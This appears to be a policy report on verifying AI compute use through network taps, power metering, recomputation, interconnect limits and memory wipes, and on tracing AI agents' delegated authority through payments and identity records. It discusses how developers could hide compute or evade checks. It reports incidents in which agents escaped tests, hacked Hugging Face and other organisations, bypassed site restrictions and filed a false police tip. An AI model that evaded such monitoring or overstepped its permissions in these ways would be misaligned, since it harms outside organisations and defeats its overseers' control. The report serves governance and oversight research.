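3. Later, the regulator picks some hashes at random, and the developer loads the matching traffic into a guarded set of computers with no outside connection.
4. Those computers confirm that the traffic matches the hashes, test it against the rule, and release an answer in a format both sides agreed on beforehand.

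The developer has to commit to its records before it knows which ones the regulator will pick, so it can't alter only those.

Cankaya assumes that neither side will trust the other's chips. The taps would therefore have simple circuits that nobody can reprogram, and several processors from different supply chains would calculate each hash and compare results. Guards, cameras and random inspections would protect the wiring. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept the system only if it costs less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent.

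*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) would put the tap where the data center connects to the outside world, which leaves fewer cables to guard than tapping between the racks. But a training run whose data was already in the building could continue for months without sending anything out, so this design needs a way to account for work done inside.

### Power meters

Analog sensors can help with that accounting. The regulator uses the power readings to estimate how much work the chips could have done, reruns a sample of the declared jobs to estimate how much work they needed, and compares the totals. If the readings imply a million H100-hours in a day and the declared jobs needed 930,000, the other 70,000 could be a hidden workload or chips waiting for data.

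The margin of error in measuring compute determines how much of it a developer could hide. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets a target of at most 10 percent error when converting an H100's power use into compute. A tenth of one Abilene building is about 12,700 H100-equivalents. Running at 40 percent of peak for 90 days, that hardware would perform roughly 4 × 10²⁵ operations, four times the EU's threshold.

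Power readings have the advantage of revealing little about a company's methods. *AViD Workshop 2026* also suggests that measurements taken from outside the hardware may resist some kinds of manipulation better than reports from hardware that an adversary controls. A developer can still alter the power its calculations draw by changing their order and size. Baker and colleagues list predicting a job's normal power use among the unsolved problems.

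### Rechecking a small sample

A regulator with a record of a model's inputs and outputs can run the declared model again on the same inputs. This is called *recomputation*, and it takes little compute if the regulator reruns only a random sample.

Suppose a data center produces 10 million outputs in a day. The developer declares that they all came from an approved model, but 0.1 percent of them, or 10,000, came from another one. The regulator rechecks 0.1 percent of all outputs at random. Each false output then has a 99.9 percent chance of escaping, so

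chance of catching at least one = 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

With 1,000 false outputs the chance of detection would fall to 63 percent, and with 100 to about 10 percent. A developer could therefore get away with a little cheating on any given day, but probably not with a large or lasting operation. Cankaya points out that a state cheating in secret fails if it is caught once, so detection doesn't have to be nearly certain each time.

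The calculation assumes that repeating an honest computation gives the same output, which often isn't true. Computers round numbers, so adding the same ones in a different order can give a slightly different total, and chips working in parallel don't always use the same order. A tiny difference can change which word the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too. In models that send each token to a few specialized "experts", a small difference can also send a token to a different expert.

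*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* puts the natural error rate of current prototypes at 1 percent. At that rate, rechecking 10,000 outputs would produce about 100 innocent mismatches, give or take 10. The false outputs in the example would add about 10 more, which is within normal variation. If the regulator rechecked 90,000 outputs, it would expect 900 innocent mismatches, give or take 30, and the 90 false outputs would begin to stand out. Even this larger check would fail if the developer quietly reduced its innocent errors and put false outputs in their place.

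A better remedy is to make the calculation repeatable. Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype for this at the May workshop. The developer would have to keep it working through every software update.

Some mismatches will remain, and the two sides need to agree in advance on how to handle them. Cankaya gives the example of a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory. The agreement will soon collapse if the regulator treats every such error as a treaty violation, but cheaters will claim "malfunction" if the regulator accepts that as an excuse. Cankaya proposes that the developer disclose more at each stage of an inquiry until both sides can establish whether the cause was a fault or a deliberate breach.

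*Zero-knowledge proofs* might eventually replace recomputation. They prove mathematically that a computer carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing private contents such as the weights. Producing one has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than the inference itself. The gap has narrowed over the past two years, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, and proofs that keep up with a leading model are plausible in the coming years.

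### Limiting the traffic between chips

A regulator that only wants to prevent large training runs might not need to examine individual outputs. Chips that train a model together have to exchange *gradients*, the corrections to the weights, after every step, while copies of a finished model can answer customers' questions without communicating with one another. An *interconnect limit* caps the traffic between groups of chips at a level that severely hampers training but still allows finished models to answer questions.

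Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, illustrate the difference with DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes each, its gradients come to

671 × 10⁹ parameters × 2 bytes ≈ 1.34 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.34 terabytes.

In training, each group of chips would have to send and receive a full set of gradients perhaps every ten seconds. At 1 megabyte (MB) per second, sending the gradients once would take more than 15 days. A group of 72 chips serving the same model to customers needs only about 1.4 MB per second.

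The two researchers tested the idea on two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Training produced 2 to 3 gigabytes of traffic per second between the servers, while answering text requests averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Generating images came closest to their proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second, peaking at about 0.7 megabytes. Loading a model onto the chips briefly exceeded the limit, so a working system would need an exception for that.

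They then tried DiLoCo, a training method designed for slow connections. The servers exchanged updates only once every 500 steps, and total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 GB. The alarm still went off because each exchange caused a burst of 150 to 200 MB per second. A developer willing to train more slowly could spread the exchanges out. Sending 100 GB without exceeding the researchers' other alarm level of 2 GB an hour would take 50 hours, whereas the ordinary run moved its data in about an hour and a half. By these figures, the limit would make such training about 35 times slower.

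The experiment is good evidence that training and inference produce very different traffic, at least with today's usual methods. It does little to show whether monitoring would catch a hostile developer, because the monitoring program ran on the machines it was meant to police, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable." The experiment also used four chips, while one Abilene building has 50,000. The method's main advantage is that engineers could install a basic version in a few weeks, with no new hardware and without exposing the content of the traffic.

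### Wiping a server's memory

A developer that can't move much data might let it build up inside a server, for example as a secretly modified model. Regulators could counter this by having the developer periodically erase the server's memory and reload only an approved model, but they would also need proof that the erasure was complete.

*Memory Wipes*, by the hardware engineering company Amodo, reports a test of one method. The server fills its memory with values it calculates from a starting number supplied by the regulator. The regulator then asks for the values at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each reply. A server that had kept something else in that space would have to recalculate the missing value. In Amodo's setup this takes at least 65,536 steps, and the processor can do only about 40,900 in a millisecond, so the answer would arrive too late.

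Amodo ran its tests on a set of Nvidia H200 chips and scaled up the results. It estimates that erasing the working memory of a unit of newer GB200 chips would take 43 minutes, and that erasing the disks as well would take about a day. The test disk, advertised at 4,000 MB per second, averaged 160 MB per second once its fast cache was full. Amodo corrected an earlier version of the results that had left out part of the security requirement.

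A 43-minute wipe once a day would take up 3 percent of a data center's working time, which seems tolerable. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* calls for wipes every few minutes, which is impossible if each one takes 43 minutes. The disks could perhaps go in a separate, monitored part of the building. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

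### The scheme in "Plan A"

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* combines these methods in "Plan A," a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast. To make sure that data centers do only permitted inference, inspectors would remove the fast network between racks and limit traffic on the remaining one. They would also have operators wipe the memory periodically. Finally, inspectors would record the traffic and replay a sample of it with approved models and code.

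The parts compensate for one another to some extent. The traffic limit slows the exchange of gradients, wiping removes whatever has built up in the meantime, and replay checks that the data leaving a rack is what the developer says it is. But none of this works on chips the inspectors don't know about. *Additional research for Plan A* discusses the project's estimate that China, starting a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Before allowing for the chance of detection, the median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which is more than Colossus 2 has today.

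Some of the equipment is now reaching the pilot stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a trial of recomputation with network taps on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, is running racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the failures as well as the successes. Lucid's project may be the more valuable, because Amodo's survey ranks testing against attackers among the least developed parts of the field.

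### Check inference first, or training too?

Researchers disagree about whether to begin with inference. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* argues for it on economic grounds. A government could verify a complete shutdown by looking for power use and cooling, but the shutdown would deprive people of AI assistants they value. If inspectors could confirm that chips were running only approved models, they could stay useful during a pause on training. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* also recommends starting with an inference-only demonstration on existing hardware.

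This technology also has commercial value, so companies might pay for it before any treaty requires it. Customers and auditors want to know that the model answering them is the one that outsiders tested, and developers want to know that no insider has tampered with it. Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that would "sign" a model's outputs to show which weights produced them.

The main objection is that inference is also a large part of training. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at problems are inference, and only the later adjustment of the weights looks like training on the network. A developer could have its monitored chips generate the attempts and use a small hidden cluster for the adjustments. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that current prototypes would probably do little to stop this. It names three improvements, any one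 of which would probably make such training impractical with today's algorithms:

- proof that declared work accounts for more than 95 percent of the computation;
- memory wipes every few minutes;
- recomputation accurate enough to leave less than 0.01 percent of the traffic unexplained.

The last would be a hundredfold improvement on the 1 percent error in current prototypes. The author later became more optimistic and expected researchers to prototype some of these measures within months, but warned that AI systems that can invent new algorithms might find ways around all of them.

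Other researchers want to verify training directly. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) observe that compute thresholds currently rely on self-reporting because there is no technical way to verify training, and they argue that zero-knowledge methods could provide one. A simpler method is to have the developer save copies of the model throughout training. An inspector picks two neighboring copies at random, repeats the steps between them with the declared code and data, and checks that the earlier copy turns into the later one. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might design code or data to fool these partial reruns, and that nobody yet has reliable tests for this.

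Inference-only checks would suit a complete pause, if the improvements above work. They can't enforce the EU's threshold or a treaty ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, because both allow some training and someone has to measure it. Starting with inference still seems sensible as engineering, since the taps, hashes and repeatable software would also be useful for checking training. But a government would be taking a risk if it signed a pause on the assumption that an inference-only system already prevents training.

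### Two racks running the same model

These tools could also make some limits on internal use verifiable. For example, a data center operator might run the same permitted model on two identical racks, using one to serve customers and the other, against the rules, to write training code for the model's successor.

| What an inspector could examine | Customer rack | Research rack |
|---|---|---|
| Signed statement of the model and software | Permitted model | Permitted model |
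| Rerun of sampled outputs | Match | Match |
| Power use and volume of traffic | Normal for inference | Normal for inference |
| Accounts that sent the requests | Customers | The developer's researchers |
| Text of the requests | Mixed, including some code | Mostly training code |
| Where the outputs went | Outside the company | The company's own code library |

Even the best equipment may not be able to tell the first three rows apart. Hardware can identify the model and show how much work it did, when and on which chips, but the purpose of the work appears only in the company's records or in the text itself.

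Cankaya considers the use of a permitted model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect, and therefore proposes recording the text of inputs and outputs. An AI classifier inside the sealed computers could read a random sample and report only what share of it concerned AI research. This would help, but text alone can be ambiguous, since a student using the customer rack may be writing training code for a class. The inspector would need to know whose account sent the request to tell the student from an employee, and even then an employee could open an ordinary customer account.

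Some rules on internal use avoid this problem. If staff may use only models that have passed a safety test, the inspector only has to identify the model on each rack, and Amodo lists almost the same claim among those it hopes to make provable. A ceiling on all inference, internal and external, also requires no judgment about purpose. A separate ceiling on internal inference is harder to verify. The company could reserve certain racks for staff and connect the customer racks only to the public service, so that taps could count staff and customer traffic separately, but the internal count would still miss employees using customer accounts.

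A ban on using AI for AI research would take much more than hardware evidence to enforce, as would the nine-month wait that the AI Futures Project suggested before a company uses a new model for such research. Hardware would show that the new model was running, but an auditor would still have to find out who it was running for and why.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments could get such information without waiting for new hardware. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading companies, with read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code libraries and data on chip use. They could follow the research rack's outputs into the code library and see what the team was building, but they would also see a great deal that the company and its government want to keep secret.

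### Trade secrets

An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argues that better verification can make its own problems worse. Each additional assurance may expose valuable information. Hiding more information leaves more doubt, which domestic opponents of an agreement can use to demand further checks. Better AI analysis helps inspectors find violations but also helps spies infer unrelated secrets from the same data.

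The usual reply is to have a computer examine the secrets instead of a human inspector. Lawfare points out that human inspectors remember what they see, while both sides can check a program line by line to confirm that it releases only the agreed result. In Cankaya's design, confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes adding enclosures, sensors, jamming and surprise inspections to stop leaks through radio signals and other unintended routes. It estimates that the materials would cost less than 1 percent as much as the cluster.

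How much protection this gives depends on the size of the secret. At 1,000 bits per second, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, while leaking a page of text that explains a new training method would take less than half a minute. The safeguards are therefore more convincing for weights than for ideas, though a rival may want the ideas most.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes verification hardware built for a narrow purpose and a data center that both governments have checked. Simple devices are easier to inspect for hidden functions. The shared data center would still hold sensitive material during analysis, so both would need to trust its guards and locks.

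### Surveillance and remote control

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* addresses another fear, that governments will end up monitoring everyone's computers. It argues that Plan A's rules would not reach phones and laptops because they mainly cover specialized chips such as the H100, which costs about $40,000. Combining hundreds of small chips into a substitute would be slow and expensive. Baker and colleagues also limit their proposals to large-scale use.

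This addresses concerns about owning a computer better than concerns about using AI. A person's phone may be exempt, but the chatbot on it runs in a data center where a tap might record the conversation. Inspectors would learn very little about any one user if they only ever received hashes and sampled statistics, but a later government could keep the taps and change the rules about what they release. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, argue that well-designed chips could enforce rules without intrusive surveillance, and recommend a publicly funded, open research program to build them. Open designs would at least let outsiders see what the devices can collect.

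Remote control is a more serious concern with features inside the chip. If a chip needs regular permission to keep working, whoever issues that permission has power over the chip's owner, even if the owner has broken no rule. Anyone who stole the keys would have the same power. A tap that only copies traffic can't switch anything off, which is a reason to prefer it when governments want verification without automatic enforcement.

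Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement action taken through the hardware. That would stop the United States from disabling a Chinese data center unilaterally. But if China's approval were required, China could veto any action against itself, and the United States would have to fall back on sanctions or other outside pressure.

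## The authority given to agents, and why it leaves so little trace

Even a device that identified every model in a data center would not show what those models are allowed to do outside it. An agent acts through other systems, such as a bank's payment service or a government website, and its permissions are mostly stored there or in the software of the customer who set it up. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* quotes Kok Tin Gan, head of the cybersecurity firm NyxLab, as saying that controlling agents is increasingly about "what authorities they possess, which actions require approval."

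### The parts of an agent's authority

Delegated authority has five parts. The table applies them to the accounting firm's invoice-paying agent and to one with much more freedom.

| Part | Accounting firm's agent | An agent with more authority |
|---|---|---|
| Systems it can reach | Email and the payment system | Also payroll and customer files |
| What it may change or spend | $5,000 a month | $5 million a month |
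| How long it runs | Until it finishes the day's invoices | Around the clock |
| When a person must approve | For invoices of $500 or more | Never |
| Whether its acts can be undone | The firm can cancel payments until evening | Payments are final at once |

The parts affect one another. If the agent approves 20 invoices an hour at just under $500 each, it reaches the $5,000 ceiling in half an hour. If the firm raises only the ceiling, to $5 million, the agent needs about 500 hours, or three weeks of continuous work, to reach it, and somebody would probably look at the accounts before then. If the firm also drops the $500 rule, a single invoice could use up the whole $5 million. A regulator that limited one part and ignored the others might achieve very little.

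Authority is different from capability, which is what a model could do if someone let it. A model that can find flaws in banking software may have permission only to read invoices, while a much weaker one may have the password to the firm's bank account.

Authority is also different from autonomy in practice, meaning how much the agent does without anyone directing or checking it. Suppose a clerk has to approve every payment an agent makes, receives 400 requests a day and clicks "approve" on each one within two seconds. The agent isn't authorized to pay anyone by itself, but it effectively does, and an inspector would see nothing wrong in the approval log without checking how long the clerk took.

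### Two firms and one setting

Suppose two firms buy access to the same model from the same supplier, which runs it for both on the same chips. Each firm's agent handles 200 invoices a day. At the first firm the agent drafts each payment and a clerk sends it, while at the second the agent both drafts and sends it.

If an invoice takes 5,000 tokens, each firm uses a million tokens a day. For a model with 400 billion parameters, that is about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations, or roughly half an hour on one H100 at 40 percent of peak. Sending the payment might take the second agent another 50 tokens per invoice, which adds 20 seconds a day, too little for any power meter in a data center to detect.

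The model's training compute is the same for both firms, and a signed statement from the chips would identify the same model. Even if the supplier read every request, it might not be able to tell the firms apart. Both agents could issue identical payment instructions, which the first firm's payment software would hold for the clerk and the second firm's would let through. In that case, the supplier wouldn't see the 20 seconds either.

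But the consequences are quite different. If the agent enters the wrong account number on one invoice in a thousand, it makes a mistake every five days on average. At the second firm, each mistake sends money to a stranger. A clerk who catches nine mistakes in ten reduces these misdirected payments to one every 50 days.

Either firm could adopt the other's arrangement in seconds, and change back before an inspection. An inspector would need the history of the setting as well as its current value. The bank's records may be more useful for this than anything the supplier has.

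### What a supplier can see

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some of the best evidence on how people supervise agents. The researchers sampled 998,481 *tool calls*, which are a model's requests to use a tool, for example to run code or send a message, from the company's public API. Privacy rules kept them from reading the data, so they had Claude classify each call. They also studied the coding tool Claude Code, where they could follow a session from beginning to end.

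About 80 percent of the tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way. The 73 percent is probably too high. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications, it was nearly always right that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported a person where there was none. Only 0.8 percent of the actions seemed irreversible, such as emailing a customer, but that is about 8,000 actions in the sample.

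Human involvement also fell as tasks became more complex, from 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks to 67 percent on the most complex. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps.

In the Claude Code results, users gave the agent more authority as they gained experience, without any change of model. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, they did so more than 40 percent of the time. They were still paying attention, since experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for new users.

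A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, and half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that people were giving its models less autonomy than the models could handle. A regulator that reviewed agents only when a developer released a new model would miss this kind of growth.

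Anthropic also measured its own staff's use of Claude Code. From August to December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. These figures are useful evidence about internal use, but they cover only one product, and Anthropic published them voluntarily.

Even the supplier has a limited view of what its customers' agents do:

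- It can't reliably link separate API requests, so it sees single actions and not the sequence they belong to.
- It can't tell whether the financial trades that Claude orders ever take place, or whether a person reviews them first. This is the difference between the two firms.
- To protect privacy, it leaves out activities that only a few customers carry out. If one company let an agent run a chemical plant, the results would not show it.

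The study also doesn't cover other developers' models, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering. Its data end in early 2026, before Fable 5 went on sale. A later study by Anthropic continues to April and covers about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people, but all of them were using Claude Code. It found that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

### Should a person have to approve every action?

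Based on these results, Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval of every action. It argues that such rules would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer, and that what matters is whether a person can monitor the agent and step in.

This argument is fairly convincing for programming. A programmer can test the agent's code and usually undo a bad change, so watching the agent and interrupting it may work as well as approving each step. Anthropic accepts that the pattern may not carry over to fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. The argument is weaker still for payments, which may be final before anyone can interrupt.

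An approval rule is also easier to enforce, because each approval leaves a record that an inspector can count. A rule that people must be "in a position to intervene" is closer to what matters, but an inspector would have to judge compliance from staffing, alerts and how quickly someone could stop the agent. The clerk who approves 400 payments unread would comply with the approval rule but not with this one. One compromise is to require approval only for actions that are irreversible or above a certain value, and to monitor the rest. In Anthropic's sample, fewer than one action in a hundred seemed irreversible, so requiring approval only for those would not slow most work much.

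### What developers disclose

Developers could at least tell the public how much their agents can do unsupervised. The AI Agent Index, an academic survey of 30 prominent agents, rates their autonomy on a scale where higher levels mean less user involvement. Chat agents, which wait for the user after each turn, are at levels 1 to 3. Agents that operate a web browser are at levels 4 to 5 and give the user little opportunity to step in mid-task.

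Agents sold to businesses are harder to assign to a level. People direct them closely during setup, at levels 1 to 2, but the finished agents often run at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an event such as an incoming email, with no person involved. An inspector who watched only the setup would greatly underestimate how independently the agents run.

Developers disclose little about the safety of their agents. Only half of the 30 agents' developers publish a safety framework. Only one of the five Chinese agents has a published framework, though the index notes that this may reflect documentation habits rather than a lack of safeguards. heise online's *AI agents* reports that only four of the 13 highly autonomous agents have a published safety assessment, and 25 of the 30 have no published results from internal safety testing.

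These figures describe products, and a product's safety assessment can't show what a particular customer lets the product do. The index also leaves out many agents, because it covers only those that were publicly available, worked off the shelf and served general purposes at the end of 2025. An agent that a bank builds for its own payments department meets none of these criteria, and neither does one that an AI developer uses only for its own research.

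Surveys of organizations that use agents could fill some of this gap. Anthropic cites a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which found that most of the agents respondents regularly used were simple and supervised by people. That fits Anthropic's own figures reasonably well. But respondents can report only the authority they believe their agents have, and in 2026 even leading AI developers were wrong about how much authority their own agents had.

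### Finding out from the damage

When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face was the first to report it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system." The company did not know whose system it was, and Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, points out that it described the model behind the intrusion as "still not known."

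The agents' owner, OpenAI, identified the source of the attack. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on July 19 led the company to investigate unusual activity on its own systems. It connected this activity to Hugging Face on July 20 and announced the link the next day. By then, the public had known about the attack for five days without knowing who was responsible.

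OpenAI might have found out sooner. One of its teams had noticed an agent getting forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who handled a related security incident in early July did not realize how significant the agents' activity was.

The scale of the attack took even longer to emerge. METR published its investigation on August 26, five weeks after OpenAI's announcement. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR found about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, whereas earlier accounts had suggested one or two.

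OpenAI formally granted these agents very little authority. It had not given many of them internet access or permission to communicate with one another, so an auditor who read only the settings would have concluded that they could not reach Hugging Face. To verify a limit on delegated authority, an auditor therefore has to check both what the agent is permitted to do and whether anything stops it from doing more.

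Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the company's hacking incidents to a configuration mistake. Its models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three intrusions on July 30. In August, while gathering material for METR, the company came across transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth intrusion from January. Anthropic had not known for about seven months that its model had broken into someone else's system.

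Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is good evidence that records can reveal what an agent did, even months later, if the owner keeps them and can search them. An accounting firm with one agent would probably have neither the transcripts nor the staff to review them.

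### A tip to the Philadelphia police

Smaller actions are easier to miss. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, ran commands on a server, or worked around restrictions to reach data. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. The company considered these cases much less severe than the hacking incidents, and said the ones it had identified had "minimal real-world impact." It did not name the organizations, partly at their request.

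Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On July 18 the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. The police learned of this 81 days later, on October 7, when Anthropic told them. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the police complained that the company had not informed them for months.

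In this case outsiders had a trace all along, because the false tip was in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to the police. The police had no reason to pick it out from the other spam, and they connected it with an AI model only after Anthropic told them what to look for. Hugging Face, by contrast, could hardly overlook an intruder in its servers. Outsiders are therefore most likely to discover an agent's authority when the agent does something dramatic. If the second firm's agent pays every invoice correctly for three years, nobody outside the firm has any reason to ask who makes the payments.

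These incidents can't show how often agents exceed their authority. They all come from developers' tests and internal use, often with weaker safeguards than customers get, and most are public because the developers looked for and disclosed them. Customers' agents may cause fewer such incidents, or customers may not be looking for them.

For whoever controls an agent's access, stopping the agent is much easier than discovering what it has been doing. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. That removes a whole category of authority without changing the models or the chips. But the public has only the company's word that this happened, and a regulator would need access to Anthropic's systems to confirm that the connection was off or to notice if someone turned it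 back on.

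## Payments, identity and cloud records as evidence of what agents may do

An outsider can seldom see an agent's settings, but most agents need something from other institutions. An agent needs a bank or card company to accept its payments, and it needs an account to use someone else's computers. Each institution has to decide whether to serve the agent, and it usually keeps a record. That record is evidence of the agent's delegated authority (what its owner lets it do without asking), and both the institution and the owner have it.

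Suppose an engineering firm tells its agent to spend up to $5,000 on cloud computing to simulate wind on a new bridge. The agent rents H100s at $2.40 an hour and buys 2,000 hours for $4,800. At 40 percent of peak speed, the chips perform about 3 × 10²¹ operations, less than a three-thousandth of the EU's threshold for training compute. A regulator that watched only large training runs would miss this job, but a payment company, an identity service and the cloud provider could each have evidence of what the firm allowed its agent to do.

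### A signed mandate for $5,000

An ordinary card payment doesn't show whether a person or a program pressed the button. Payment systems assume that a human is "directly clicking 'buy' on a trusted website," as the home page of Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, puts it. AP2 adds *mandates*, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy and pay for. Under the specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the firm could buy its computing like this:

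1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. They might limit it to cloud computing, to $5,000 and to the next two days.
2. A trusted screen, perhaps in the firm's banking app, shows these limits to an employee, who signs them. Ordinary software has to run this screen, because AP2 treats any language model in the process as a potential attacker. The mandates include the agent's public key, which ties them to that agent.
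3. The agent chooses a cloud provider, which signs an offer of 2,000 hours for $4,800.
4. The agent uses its own key to sign two "closed" mandates for exactly that offer.
5. The company that holds the firm's card details checks the payment against the limits and releases the details. The cloud provider checks the purchase. The provider and its payment processor then issue signed receipts.

If an employee is present, the employee signs the closed mandates instead, so the record shows whether a person or the agent approved the final purchase. A payment company using AP2 could therefore tell the two accounting firms apart, even if the model's supplier couldn't. The payment company still wouldn't know whether the clerk had read the screen before signing.

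The evidence is spread across several companies. The cloud provider has the purchase mandate, while the card network, the payment processor and the holder of the card details may have the payment mandate. The agent can have both. *Agents of Commerce*, which describes an earlier version with three mandates, explains that a payment processor could check the record after a mistaken or fraudulent purchase to see who was accountable. A regulator with the legal power to demand both mandates could do the same.

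However, AP2 doesn't specify how long companies must keep the records or how to retrieve them. Each company also sees only the limits it needs for its own check, so the cloud provider might never learn what else the firm had authorized. The specification doesn't yet cover an agent that passes its mandate to another agent.

An agent may not present a second open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected. The rule is meant to stop the agent from using one mandate for several purchases. If a faulty agent ignored the rule and bought from two cloud providers, it could spend $9,600, and neither provider would know about the other's sale. The company with the card details could notice if both payments went through it.

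Visa's scheme instead produces evidence that an agent has been approved. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, Visa vets agents and gives each approved one a unique key, which the agent uses to sign its visits to a merchant's website. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications* describes this as a way for merchants to tell legitimate agents from "nefarious bots." The signature would show the cloud provider that a Visa-approved agent had arrived, but wouldn't by itself prove that the firm had set a $5,000 limit. Digital Transactions reports that Mastercard is building a similar signing method, called Web Bot Auth, into its Agent Pay scheme, and that American Express will use it too.

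The number of firms backing these schemes is a poor measure of how much they are used. More than 60 firms supported AP2 when Google announced it in September 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The specification is still at version 0.2, and the AP2 project says its core work will continue at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes login standards. Visa said its first specifications applied only to its own network. In December 2026 an agent can still pay with an ordinary card number, so when a payment has no mandate, a regulator can tell almost nothing about whether an agent made it.

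### Credentials of the agent's own

After paying, the agent has to log in to use the chips. Many websites let people share limited access to their accounts without sharing a password. For example, a traveler can let an online calendar read their airline bookings, and the airline gives the calendar a *token*, a digital pass for that purpose. The usual standard for this is OAuth 2.0. An extension called OpenID Connect also lets a website confirm who the traveler is.

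South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose extending these standards to agents with three linked tokens.

| Token | What it contains | In the bridge example |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | Who the person is | An engineer at the firm |
| Agent-ID token | Which agent it is, and perhaps its abilities and limitations | The firm's purchasing agent |
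| Delegation token | What the person allows the agent to do, and until when | Run the simulation and read the bridge files until Friday |

The engineer logs in to an identity service and registers the agent there. The engineer then signs the delegation token, which refers to the other two tokens so the cloud provider can check that all three belong together. The delegation token can also include an address where the provider can check whether the engineer has withdrawn permission.

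The hardest part is writing down what the agent may do. A colleague would understand "Use only what the simulation needs", but ordinary software can't enforce it. South and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the files, tools and services an agent can reach, in a format that software can check. An agent without access to the payroll folder can't open it, even if it tries to follow a malicious instruction hidden on a web page. A language model could turn the engineer's plain-English request into such rules for the engineer to approve. But the engineer may miss a translation mistake, and the rules may become outdated as the project changes.

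Identification can also help people who never agreed to deal with an agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) discusses *agent identifiers*, which an operator could attach to an agent's messages, purchases and requests. An identifier might show only that an AI was involved, or it might identify a particular agent and link to an "agent card" listing its underlying model, its permissions and the people responsible for it. If someone reported an agent for running a financial scam, a regulator could look up the card and ask the operator to investigate or shut the agent down.

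Such an identifier would have helped the Philadelphia police trace their false tip. It probably wouldn't have helped Hugging Face much, since an agent that breaks into a server doesn't have to identify itself. Identifiers are also less useful if an agent creates other agents to do part of the work. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that no method existed for determining when an agent had done this.

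The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to turn such ideas into practical guidance. Its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the project would focus on agents inside businesses and exclude external agents from untrusted sources. That is a sensible place to start, but a regulator would probably worry most about those external agents.

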